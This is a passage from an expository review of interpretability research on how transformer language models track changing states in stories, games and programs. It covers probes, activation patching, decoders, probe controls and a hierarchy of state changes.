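Two measurements distinguish the algorithms. The first is a probe at each layer that tests whether the current order can be decoded there. The second is activation patching with two sequences that differ only in their first rearrangement. At a chosen layer, the experimenter replaces one sequence's hidden states with the other's, starting at the first token and gradually extending the replacement to later tokens. The number of tokens that must be replaced to produce the other sequence's answer shows how far information about the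 first rearrangement has travelled by that layer. The table gives each algorithm's predictions for a sequence of eight rearrangements.

| Algorithm | What each layer does | Current orders a probe can read | Tokens to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | applies one more change | one more at each layer | one more at each layer |
| Parallel | a fixed number of layers combines all the changes | none, then all eight together | only the first, then all eight |
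| Associative | joins neighbouring stretches of changes, doubling their length | 1, 2, 4, then 8 | 1, 2, 4, then 8 |
| Parity-associative | early layers find the parity, and later ones join stretches to find the rest | parity for all eight early on, full orders as in the associative row | as in the associative row if the two sequences have the same parity, otherwise all eight once the model has found the parity |

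### Eight swaps in three rounds

The associative algorithm, which computer scientists call an associative scan, is easiest to follow with an example. Four objects start in a row in the order A B C D. Eight swaps then exchange the objects in these pairs of positions: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 1 and 3, 3 and 4, 2 and 4. A person would probably apply them one at a time, in eight steps.

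The scan instead combines neighbouring swaps. Each entry in the table shows the order A B C D would end up in if only the listed swaps happened.

| Round | Swaps joined | Result on A B C D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | B C A D |
| 1 | 3–4 | B A D C |
| 1 | 5–6 | C D A B |
| 1 | 7–8 | A C D B |
| 2 | 1–4 | C B D A |
| 2 | 5–8 | C A B D |
| 3 | 1–8 | D C B A |

Joining two stretches of swaps means applying the later stretch's rearrangement to the order the earlier one produced. The entry for swaps 5 to 8, C A B D, means that the first place receives the item from the third, the second receives the item from the first, the third receives the item from the second, and the fourth keeps its item. Applying this to C B D A, the order after swap 4, gives D C B A, the same result as applying the eight swaps one by one.

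The four entries in round 1 do not depend on one another, so a transformer can compute them in the same layer. Each round doubles the number of changes an entry can cover, so a hundred changes need only seven rounds (2^7 = 128). Applying one change per layer would take about a hundred layers, and the Pythia model with 160 million parameters has twelve.

The entry for swaps 5 to 8 is a rule for turning any order before swap 5 into the order after swap 8, and it would be the same if the row had started as D A C B. In the middle layers, then, the hidden states of a model using this method represent changes rather than the situation at any moment in the story.

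### What the trained models learned

Li and colleagues found the associative pattern in some models and the parity-associative pattern in others, but no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithms. They caution that matching a pattern is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the corresponding algorithm, because the model could be doing something more complicated.

Which algorithm a model learned depended partly on chance. Sometimes two training runs differed only in the order of the training data, yet one model learned the associative method and the other learned the parity-associative one. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models usually learned the associative method if they were pretrained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one if they started from scratch. Li and colleagues could also steer Pythia models toward the parity-associative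 method by first training them to predict parity alone.

The method a model uses affects how well it handles longer sequences. Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to roughly their training length and then failed abruptly, but the associative models generally stayed accurate at greater lengths. Models that used parity could still get the parity right on sequences where they got the order wrong.

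By the last layer, the token for each swap holds the current order. The model computes this order by combining swaps in progressively larger groups, rather than by updating the previous token's order. In the example, the token for swap 8 combines swaps 7 and 8, then swaps 5 to 8, then all eight, without ever using the order after swap 7. This isn't strictly incremental tracking, but it isn't on-demand reconstruction either, because the model computes the order before any question is asked.

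Some neural networks do learn the sequential method. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) examined looped transformers, which pass a text through the same layers many times. The answer for each step first became readable on the corresponding pass, so the eighth step's answer became readable on the eighth pass. Replacing the state at the eighth pass with one from another sequence made the rest of the run follow that other sequence exactly, through step 32, in all 237 tests on each of ten models. However, the models did not retain the intermediate states they had correctly worked out.

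### Gathering the changes when the question arrives

Tang and colleagues studied models that had not been trained on the tracking task, mainly Code Llama with 13 billion parameters, and checked many of the results on Llama 3.1 70B or Gemma 2 2B. Their stories come from the box task, slightly reworded so that the object always comes before the box number. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

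They trained two sets of probes on the hidden state of that final "the". The global probes predicted which box, if any, currently held each of the 100 possible objects. The local probes predicted only whether each object was in the box in question. For objects mentioned in the story, the global probes for Code Llama stayed below 30% accuracy (chance is about 12%), while the local probes came close to 90% (chance is 50%).

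The 90% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because an object can be in only one box. If the questions covered all seven boxes, a probe that always answered "no" would be right at least six times out of seven. Because accuracy could mislead here, Tang and colleagues also reported what share of the objects in the box a probe found (recall) and what share of the objects it named were really there (precision).

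| Where the probe reads Code Llama's hidden states | Objects in the box that it found | Named objects that were really there |
|---|---|---|
| Box number in each earlier operation | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 63% | 57% |

These numbers are better evidence than the accuracy scores. The contents of a box become much easier to read when the model reaches the end of the question, as one would expect if it gathers them then.

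One weakness of the first row is that Tang and colleagues probed the earlier operations only at the model's last layer. That layer mostly serves to predict the next token, which is usually a full stop after a box number. The middle layers could hold a running record of the box's contents that is gone by the last layer.

They also tested whether Code Llama applies changes one after another as it processes the final token layer by layer. If it did, the box's earlier states should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but the results showed no such order. The model seems to collect all the relevant changes at about the same time and combine them.

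To see how an object gets from the story into the answer, Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads involved. An attention head is one of several units in a layer, each of which selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. They found four groups. If the story contains "Put the watch into Box 1" and the question is about Box 1, the groups work in this order:

1. In early layers, heads at the "1" in the *put* sentence read the sentence and record where the watch comes in the order of objects.
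2. In middle layers, heads at the "1" in the question look back at the earlier "1" and collect this tag.
3. Heads at the final "the" take the tag from the "1" in the question.
4. In later layers, other heads at the final "the" use the tag to find the watch and raise its probability.

This is another lookback, and objects from the opening sentence reach the answer by almost the same route as objects that someone adds later. The two routes share many heads in the last two steps but few in the first. When Tang and colleagues swapped the first-step heads of one route into the other, performance held up well, so these heads seem to do the same job.

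Combining a box's original objects with those added later is harder. On stories with one *put*, Code Llama gave the full contents only about 19% of the time. It usually named only the original objects or only the added ones. The head-tracing experiments used only stories where the first object it named was correct.

### The removal tag

A removal is harder to trace because its only effect is that the model should not name the removed object. Tang and colleagues compared each story with a version that left out the *remove* sentence. Including the sentence made the model rank the removed object lower as an answer, relative to the other objects in the story. The effect also appeared, more weakly, when the question was about a different box.

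They then trained probes to tell, for each object and box, whether the object had never been in the box, was in it now, or had been removed. Probes could read this from the token for the object in the *remove* sentence and from the token for the box number. To find out which token's information the model uses, they erased the part of the hidden state that the probe was reading. Erasing it at the object token in an early layer made Code Llama name the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number token did not.

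The model therefore attaches its removal tag to the object, not to the object's link with one box. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model has in effect marked the jar as gone from every box. On the original box task, this always gives the right answer.

Tang and colleagues found signs of the effect outside code models, in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which they list as having no code in their initial training. They found none in Llama 2 7B.

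The tag explains the failures described earlier with the hat, the pill and the peach. Tang and colleagues tried to fix them by erasing the tag at the object in the *remove* sentence. The table shows how often the fix worked on the items the models had got wrong in this way.

| Item | Code Llama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Hat removed from a box it was not in | 66% | 59% |
| Pill removed from one box when another box also has one | 73% | 74% |
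| Peach removed and then put in another box | 24% | 50% |

Each figure is for the single layer that worked best, which makes the repair look a little better than it would with a layer chosen in advance. Llama 3.1 70B rarely failed on the peach items, so its 50% figure is based on only a few stories.

The peach items are hard to repair because the order of events matters. In the story, the peach is removed and later put in Box 0. A model that collects both events at once still needs some way to tell which came last, and erasing the tag does not provide one.

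The hat and pill results are good evidence that the tag causes the failures and isn't just correlated with them, because changing one layer fixed at least half of them.

### Why the two studies disagree

Li and colleagues found models that work out the current order after every change, while Tang and colleagues found models that gather the information they need at the end. Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording of the tasks explains the difference. Their stories name the objects in every operation, so a model can answer by finding the right names and suppressing the wrong ones. The rearrangements in Li and colleagues' task don't name any objects, so a model can't use that method.

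Wording cannot be the whole explanation. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied stories in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and someone then swaps the contents of Boxes R and S. The sentence describing the swap names no objects, yet the four models they examined (Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters) did not appear to work out the new arrangement when they read it. When asked about Box R, the models redirected the lookup to Box S's original tag and retrieved the sock from the opening sentence.

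Oh and Demberg traced this to a small set of attention heads. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of 672 heads were enough to reach 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size. They also replaced the hidden state at the full stop after the swap with one from a story with a different arrangement. This affected answers about the box in question but did not carry over the whole arrangement. Replacing the hidden state at the end of the question had a stronger effect on answers about every box.

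That comparison slightly favours their conclusion. Any model has to assemble its answer at the end of the question, so replacing the state there will always have a large effect. A new arrangement could also be spread over several tokens of the *swap* sentence, in which case replacing the full stop alone would move only part of it.

Training seems a more likely reason for the disagreement. Li and colleagues trained their models to give the correct order after each of the 100 changes, so a model that worked out the order only at the end would have failed on 99 of them. Ordinary text hardly ever lists where everything is after each event, so training on it does little to reward a model for working this out in advance. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) fits this explanation. It turned the rearrangement task into logs of Python sessions that shuffle variables, and transformers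 learned to track the shuffles only when the logs showed the state often.

A transformer can also learn to work ahead without such frequent answers. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on 17-line programs. Each line but the last sets a variable to a digit or to another variable. The last line asks for one variable's value, which takes up to four steps to find. The trained model answered over 99.9% of the questions correctly. When the researchers changed the digit at the start of a chain of assignments, they could follow the new digit from line to line through successive layers. Those lines come before the question, so their hidden states cannot depend on it.

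The model kept only the values along each chain, not a complete table of variables. Early in training, it had learned to guess the digit on the first line. This shortcut remained active in the finished model, and the step-by-step method overrode it only when the answer was not on the first line.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against pure on-demand reconstruction in a model without special training. Dai and Fan gave the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 stories containing two swaps, then replaced the hidden states of the last swap, from the eighth layer upward, with those from a story whose first swap was different. If the model only looks up each swap when the question arrives, the hidden states of the last swap should contain nothing about the first, and replacing them should not change the answers.

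After the edit, 28% to 59% of the reported locations matched the other story, depending on the condition, compared with 13% to 39% after a control edit. The model still described the first swap correctly in all 48 stories, so the edit had changed the state but not the record of events. Some of the effect of the first swap must therefore have reached the tokens of the last swap before any question appeared. When the model could reason in writing, it went back over the story and recovered from the edit in 38 of 39 cases.

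This is one experiment on one model, and the two ranges overlap. The model tracked only short histories when it didn't write out its reasoning, and it began to lose the state at three swaps. Still, the result shows that a model can have a weak running state and also look things up.

None of this research covers the strongest current models. Li and colleagues used GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Code Llama is from 2023, and Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 are from 2024. Outside researchers cannot replace hidden states in a closed model.

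Age also matters because the older models were bad at the task. With the bare prompt that Tang and colleagues used for their probes, Code Llama answered at most 23.1% of questions completely correctly, however many changes were made to the box, and Llama 3.1 70B at most 56.3%. Two worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 3.1 70B to 91.3% after one change and 57.3% after seven, but the probes did not use that prompt. Models that do the task well may work differently from models that mostly fail it. Tang and colleagues found some sign of this in Code Llama, where a removal also suppressed the objects in neighbouring boxes more than those further away. That pattern mostly disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples.

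### Whether reconstruction counts as a situation model

One could argue that a transformer can reconstruct its representation of Box 1 on demand, as long as the representation is right when someone needs it. The transformer still has every token of the story when the question arrives, so it gains little by keeping a running summary. People do not keep complete summaries either. Readers may not even track where things are unless someone asks, so a definition that requires constant tracking of everything would imply that most readers have no situation model.

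The mechanism in Code Llama does not even reconstruct the state, because reconstruction means applying the changes in order, and the removal tag ignores order. The result is closer to a list of objects associated with a box in the text, minus any marked as removed. This list is often right, but a model that finds no peach in Box 0 after someone put one there has not worked out the situation at all.

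A reconstruction that respected the order of events would deserve more credit, because it would give the model a correct situation model of whatever it was asked about while it answered. But the model would still work out each answer separately. If it reconstructs the contents of Box 2 and then of Box 6, it has no single representation that forces the map to be in only one of them, so it could be coherent only by getting each answer right.

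It is less clear that such a model would miss contradictions. A language model predicts the next token at every point in a text, and some of those predictions depend on the current state. To predict the number after "Nora took the coin out of Box", the model needs the coin's location, much as it would if someone had asked where the coin was. If it reconstructs the location there, it should give a wrong number a low probability even without a question. But "Nora went to Box 1 and took out the coin" gives the box number first. The model would then have to predict "coin" from the contents of the box, and if the earlier text implies that the box is empty, nearly any object would be improbable.

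This suggests a fairly easy test. In the contradiction story proposed earlier, someone empties Box 1 into Box 2 and the story doesn't name the coin. Nora could then take the coin out of Box 1 in either of these two wordings. Under both wordings, a model with a running state should assign a lower probability to the coin coming out of Box 1 than it does in a control story without the move. A model that reconstructs the state only when predicting the next word requires it may show the difference more clearly when the coin comes first, because it then has to predict a location, which it can look up.

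## Reading the state from a model's activations

Much of the evidence about running states comes from probes, such as the global and local ones that Tang and colleagues used to look for the contents of boxes. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain enough information to work out a fact, but the text contains that information too. The result is therefore evidence that the language model tracks the state only to the extent that the model, rather than the probe, worked out the fact.

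### Beakers and board games

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) made the first well-known claim of this kind, based on their beaker experiments. Kim and Schuster showed that the probe's accuracy came almost entirely from easy cases. The probe also got all seven beakers right at once only 14.3% of the time for T5 and 7.6% for BART, the two models studied. For T5, it was right about individual beakers 75.5% of the time, and seven independent guesses with that accuracy would all be right about 14% of the time. So the probe's answers show no sign of fitting together as a description of one situation.

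Li, Nye and Andreas also edited the hidden states, and that experiment holds up better. They wrote two texts with the same starting contents, one ending with someone draining the first beaker and the other with someone draining the second. In the hidden states for the first text, they replaced those for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding ones from the second text. The encoders in BART and T5 let tokens draw on later ones too, so a beaker's opening description can contain information about what happens to it afterwards. No real text produced this mixture, but if it represents a situation, both beakers are empty in it.

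T5 then wrote instructions that made sense with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. BART reached 57.7%, up from 20.4% and 16.1%. The models therefore use this information. But each beaker had been drained only once, the kind of change that Kim and Schuster counted as trivial.

The other early evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which players change the colour of the opponent's pieces by trapping a line of them between two of their own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the rules or a board. For each of the 64 squares, a small neural network then predicted from the hidden states, with high accuracy, whether the square was black, white or empty. Editing the board in the hidden states also changed which moves the model predicted.

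Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, did poorly, so the more powerful probes might have computed the board themselves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this caution. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) mostly resolved the doubt by showing that the model stores each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe can read the board when it uses those labels instead of black and white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found further support in larger models, including Llama 2 and Mistral.

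High probe accuracy in Othello still needs some interpreting, because most pieces are easy to place. Garg (2026) reports in *How High Is 0.6?* that a board on which no piece ever changes colour matches the real one on about 80% of squares. The original black-and-white probe closed 45% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, and the linear probe with the newer labels closed 92%.

The model's activations contain the board state, but the way the model computes it looks untidy. Researchers who examined single neurons found rules that apply to particular positions. One rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when the last move was on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It applies to only one part of the board, and rules in later layers correct the mistakes it makes when B4 or C4 already belongs to the player. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses a large collection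 of these rules, although they could not rule out that it also uses a single neat algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since automated the search for such rules.

The order of computation in a transformer helps explain why it works this way. A person updates the board after each move, starting from the previous board. A transformer finishes computing the board for each move at about the same layer, which is too late for the next move's token to build on it. It therefore has to estimate the current board from partly computed information about earlier moves. The result can still be a situation model, in the sense that the transformer represents the board and uses that representation, but a situation model built from local rules may fail on positions the rules don't cover.

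### A decoder with a memory

In November 2026, Liu tried the more ambitious task of recovering the whole state of a story after every sentence. The stories come from bAbI, a set of simple computer-generated texts in which four people move among six rooms, picking up and putting down three objects. Liu ran each story through Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and took the fourteenth-layer hidden state at the full stop of every sentence. Liu used 2,800 stories for training and 1,200 for testing.

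A linear probe trained to read each object's location was right 42.0% of the time and got no story entirely right. Liu then built a decoder that predicts where each person is and who holds each object, and works out the objects' locations from those.

The decoder treats each person's location as a chain, with one link per sentence, and does the same for each object's holder. It gives every possible chain of states y1 to yT a score and picks the highest:

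score = start(y1) + Σ ut(yt) + Σ [ A(yt−1, yt) + Bt(yt−1, yt) ]

Here ut measures how well a state fits sentence t by itself. A measures how plausible each transition between states is in general, and it mostly favours staying in the same state. Bt also scores transitions, but the decoder computes it from the hidden state for sentence t, so a sentence about Mary walking can make a change in her location likely. This kind of model is a conditional random field.

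A fixed rule then gives the object's location after each sentence:

- If someone holds the object, it is wherever that person is.
- If nobody holds it, it is wherever it was after the previous sentence.

At the start its location is unknown. The table applies the rule to a story of three sentences.

| Sentence | Mary's location | Who holds the football | Football's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary went to the kitchen. | kitchen | nobody | unknown |
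| Mary picked up the football. | kitchen | Mary | kitchen |
| Mary went to the garden. | garden | Mary | garden |

The third sentence does not mention the football. The decoder only needs to read from that sentence's hidden state that Mary has moved to the garden, because the holder chain carries "Mary" forward from the second sentence as the football's holder, and the rule gives the football its holder's location.

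| What the decoder predicts | How it links sentences | Locations right | Stories entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object locations, with a linear probe | not at all | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Object locations, with a small neural network | links that depend on the sentence | 51.5% | 1.7% |
| People and holders | not at all | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| People and holders | the same links for every sentence | 67.4% | 3.5% |
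| People and holders | links that depend on the sentence | 98.1% | 82.8% |

The last three rows use the same kind of small neural network to read the hidden states. Accuracy becomes high only when the decoder learns which sentences change something, in addition to splitting the problem into people and holders and assuming that things tend to stay where they are. The best chain for a whole story can draw on later sentences, but this explains little of the 98.1% accuracy, because a version that used only the story so far reached 97.3%.

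### Who does the tracking

The 98.1% result could mean either that Qwen keeps an accurate record of the story and the decoder reads it out, or that each hidden state contains only the event in its own sentence and the decoder does the tracking.

The scores without links support the second reading. A decoder that looked at each sentence separately got people's locations right only 50.9% of the time and holders 74.6%, but with links that depended on the sentence, the figures rose to 98.7% and 99.4%. If the full stop's hidden state had contained a complete and easily read record of where everyone was, the decoder would have had little need for a memory. The results for different language models also support this reading. Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters gave 98.0% and four larger models gave 97.2% to 98.7%, which would be strange if the state tracking happened mainly in the language models.

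Liu also ran the decoder on only the input embeddings of the current sentence. An input embedding is the fixed vector that a language model assigns to a token before its first layer. It is the same whatever came earlier, so the decoder received the words of the sentence but nothing Qwen had computed from context. The decoder reached 98.5%, slightly above the 98.1% it reached with Qwen's hidden states. It can therefore do the tracking on its own, and its accuracy is no evidence that Qwen does any.

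This does not show that Qwen loses track, because it may keep the information at other tokens or in other layers, or assemble it when a question arrives, as Code Llama seems to do with boxes. A better way to measure Qwen's own contribution would be to compare how well a probe without any memory predicts the state from Qwen's hidden states and from the embeddings. The embeddings for a sentence about John contain nothing about where Mary is, so if the probe predicted Mary's location better from the hidden states, the improvement would have to come from what Qwen carried forward.

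### Controls that a probe should pass

The best-known safeguard comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

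A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so a good score from that probe is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is an odd substitute for language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it has the same tag in every sentence, so the ideal strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. Newer controls keep more of the real task's structure. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), each sequence gets another sequence's labels, which preserves how states typically follow one another. Its control probes stayed at the baseline on all three tasks, while the real ones were almost perfect on two of them. *Chain-of-Thought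 Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among hidden states at the same position in the text, to catch probes that exploit position.

None of these would catch the problem with Liu's decoder. If each story were given another story's labels, the decoder would have nothing to learn and would do badly on new stories. It would do much better with the real labels, and so would look highly selective. Random labels can expose a probe that memorises, but Liu's decoder computes its answers, which it can do only when the labels match the story.

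The second standard safeguard is to run the probe on an untrained language model. If the probe does equally well on a network with random parameters, it isn't reading anything the model learned in training. Li, Nye and Andreas got 64.9% with this check for the beakers, well below the 75% for trained models. But an untrained network can be a weak baseline. In their other data set, taken from a text adventure game, it scored 74.5%, while always guessing the most common final state scored 81.8%. The trained models got 95.2% and 96.9% there, although Kim and Schuster found similar problems with that data.

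Garg's proposal is to state how well simple information already predicts the answer and how well full information could, and to report where the probe falls between them:

share recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

For T5's beakers, the floor might be the 62.7% scored by repeating the starting contents, and the ceiling 100%. The probe's 75.5% is then about a third of the way from floor to ceiling. A floor that also counted a drained beaker as empty could be as high as 87.6%, the share of cases that Kim and Schuster called trivial, and the probe would be below it. The choice of floor is a judgement, so a careful study should report results for more than one.

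The table shows how Liu's decoder fares on a fuller list of safeguards.

| Safeguard | Mistake it can catch | Liu's decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | the probe memorises the answers | would probably pass |
| Input embeddings in place of hidden states | the decoder does the tracking | fails: 98.5% without context, 98.1% with it |
| Separate scores for changed and unchanged facts | the probe copies the old state | passes for people's locations: 99.6% and 98.5% |
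| Whole-story exact match | answers that are right one by one but do not fit together | 82.8%, with every mistake in the other 17% of stories |
| New wording | the probe depends on fixed phrases | not tested |
| Editing the hidden states | the model does not use what the probe reads | not tested |

Liu also tested a stronger decoder that reads the whole story in both directions. Trained on stories of about 22 sentences, it scored 97.3% on stories averaging 74. But the longer stories use the same few phrases, so this doesn't test new wording. A probing study can therefore pass several safeguards and still show very little about the language model. The embeddings control takes almost no compute and is worth running whenever a probe has a memory.

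### Probes that read whole statements

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) directly tested probes on new wording. The probes read complete statements, such as WorksAs(Laura, physicist), from the model's hidden states. Each text describes two people and gives each of them a country, a job and a favourite food, making six statements. The model was Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 further trained to follow instructions.

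The method runs four linear probes over the tokens to detect names, countries, jobs and foods, with one probe for each category. It then scores how strongly pairs of hidden states belong together and assigns each country, job or food to the name with the highest score. The score relies on the matching tags that models attach to a person and their country.

To find the tags, Feng and colleagues first moved each pair of tags to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess which person lived where. They then looked for paired changes to the hidden states of a name and a country that brought back the right answer. Changes along 50 of the 5,120 directions were enough to swap which person the model matched with which country.

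The probes were trained only on simple template sentences. For testing, GPT-3.5 rewrote other sets of statements as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. In the table, a text counts as right only if all six statements are right.

| Text | Probes | Asking the model directly |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 100% |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% |
| The stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% |
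| Template sentences, after the instruction "Always answer the opposite" | 98% | 7% |

The probes do much worse on the stories, but mostly because of single mistakes. An overlap measure that gives partial credit was 0.90 for the stories and 0.78 for the Spanish versions. Vocabulary causes some of the errors, since the food probe found the right set of foods in only 58% of the Spanish texts.

In the last row, the instruction made the model's answers worse but did not change what the probes read. In another test, Feng and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. Its answers were then never completely right, while the overlap for the probes stayed at 0.68, although they got all six statements right only 9% of the time. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text faithfully even when their answers do not. That seems right for these cases,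 but a model that follows an instruction to answer the opposite has not really lost track of the text.

It is less clear whether a probe can recover the right answer when a model has really made a mistake. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) looked at programs in which six models gave the wrong value for a variable. A probe found the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as chance. However, this was often the model's second choice, and the probe did not do better than the model's answer probabilities in any of the six models.

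The facts in these texts never change, as in the earlier work on tags, and Feng and colleagues leave changes of state to later work. Their measure is also noisy when a text includes three people. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a more reliable way to find bindings.

### Two routes to the same place

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested coherence using the models' outputs rather than their hidden states. They trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan, written as turn-by-turn directions between two of 4,580 intersections. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

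Checking that a model's next move is legal is a weak test of whether it tracks the state of the game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, where a move is legal unless the chosen column is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time.

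Their two tests examine longer continuations. For compression, they take two routes to the same state and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. For distinction, they take routes to different states and look for the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that it finds. The experiment with the turtle sentences tested something similar in people, who mixed up two wordings of the same layout but noticed when the layout changed.

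| Trained on | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Valid routes with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% |

The probe scores are excellent in all three rows, but the models trained on shortest routes usually treat two ways of reaching an intersection as if they led to different places. The last column shows how this hurts navigation when the experimenters force detours. They replaced each turn, with 1% probability, with another legal turn that still left a valid route to the destination. When the probability was 10%, the first two models completed only 8% and 3% of their routes.

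Judging these models by recall is a little unfair, since training on shortest routes teaches a model not to take legal but roundabout ones. The compression test does not have that problem, and even the model trained on random walks scored only 0.50 on it. The same pattern appeared in Othello. A model trained on championship games failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same board, while one trained on random legal games did well. Both had done about equally well on the older tests.

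Vafa and colleagues also gave ordinary language models a puzzle about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved it whenever the clues determined the seating. Its compression score was 0.21, meaning it often judged new statements differently after two sets of clues that left the same seatings possible. The best of the eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 0.53.

The test needs one adjustment for box stories. "Nora moved the coin from Box 1 to Box 2" and "Nora took the coin out of Box 1. She put it in Box 2" lead to the same state, but a good writer might well continue them differently, so requiring all the likely continuations to match would be too strict. It is enough to ask about every box and check whether the answers, and the probabilities the model gives them, agree between the two versions.

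### Changing one fact and checking the rest

Editing combines the strengths of these methods because it tests both whether the model uses the information a probe reads and whether its answers are consistent with each other. Most editing experiments check only one kind of answer, but Feng and colleagues swapped tags between two people in a text about three, then asked about all three, including the person whose tag they had not changed. They reported the lowest accuracy of the three.

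A similar test could use a story in which the situation changes, such as the one about Mary and the football. Suppose John is in the office, and after the second sentence an experimenter edits the hidden states so that a probe reads John as the football's holder. Mary then goes to the garden. The model should answer that John has the football, that it is in the office, and that Mary's hands are empty. It should also assign a low probability to "Mary put down the football" as the next sentence. It should still place Mary in the garden and any other object where it was.

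If the model says after the edit that John has the football but still places it in the garden, the edit has changed one stored fact but not the other. The closest existing experiment is Dai and Fan's edit of the last swap in Gemma 4, which they scored by the share of reported locations that changed. Counting the stories in which every answer changed together would be more informative, because two models with the same average share could have very different counts.

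## Which kinds of change are hardest to track

A change is harder to track when its result depends on earlier changes. If a story says that Nora went into the kitchen, a reader can forget every room she was in before. If it says that Nora and Sam swapped coats for the ninth time, the reader has to know who had which coat after the eighth. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts changes into four levels by this difference, and its StateBench tests (November 2026) measure how well models handle each level.

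### Four levels of difficulty

The levels correspond to four ways in which a program can set a variable.

| Kind of change | Line of code | In a story | What a reader needs to know the current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once | `let x = 4` | Nora was born in Leeds. | any mention of the value |
| Overwrite | `x = 2` | Nora went into the kitchen. | the last write |
| Self-update | `x = x + 3` | Nora flipped the light switch. | the last write and the total of all updates since |
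| Swap | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | Nora and Sam swapped coats. | the whole sequence, in order |

Flipping a light switch is a self-update because the switch's new position depends on its old one. So is moving three seats to the left at a round table. Numbers in StateBench wrap around after a maximum, as the seats do, which keeps the number of possible states finite.

The sentence about the coats gives a reader even less to go on, because it doesn't describe either coat. What Nora is wearing now depends on what Sam had on, which depends on Sam's earlier swaps. Copying causes the same problem. One StateBench format is a story about people in rooms, with lines like "Taylor moves to Bob's current location". Three such moves can swap two people's locations, with a third person keeping track of one location in the meantime.

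Most of the stories in the earlier tests contain only overwrites. "Move the map from Box 6 to Box 2" states the map's new place, so nothing before it matters. This is why the rule "last box named with the object" does so well on them. When every change names the object and its new place, the rule is correct, and a system that uses it tracks the state well enough. "Move everything in Box 1 to Box 2" doesn't name the objects, so a system must already know what Box 1 contains. If Box 3 is empty, moving everything from Box 1 to Box 3, then from Box 2 to Box 1, then from Box 3 to Box 2 swaps the contents of Boxes 1 and 2. Lee's documents about people swapping rooms require this kind of tracking from the start.

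### The algebra behind the levels

A monoid is a set of changes, considered apart from what they act on, with a rule for combining any two into a single change that has the same effect. The set must include doing nothing, and the grouping must not matter, so combining the first two of three changes and then adding the third gives the same result as combining the last two first. The associative scan depends on the grouping property. A finite monoid has a limited number of distinct changes. Mathematicians call a sequence of changes a word, and the word problem is to work out which single change the word amounts to. Applying that change to the starting state gives the current state.

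A light switch has two possible changes, "flip" and "do nothing", and two flips combine into doing nothing. A variable that a program can set to 4 or 2 has three, which are the two writes and doing nothing. Only the last write counts, so repeating a write makes no difference, whereas repeating a flip keeps switching the light on and off. Algebraists call each of these sets of changes a monoid, and a monoid is aperiodic if none of its changes cycles in this way when repeated.

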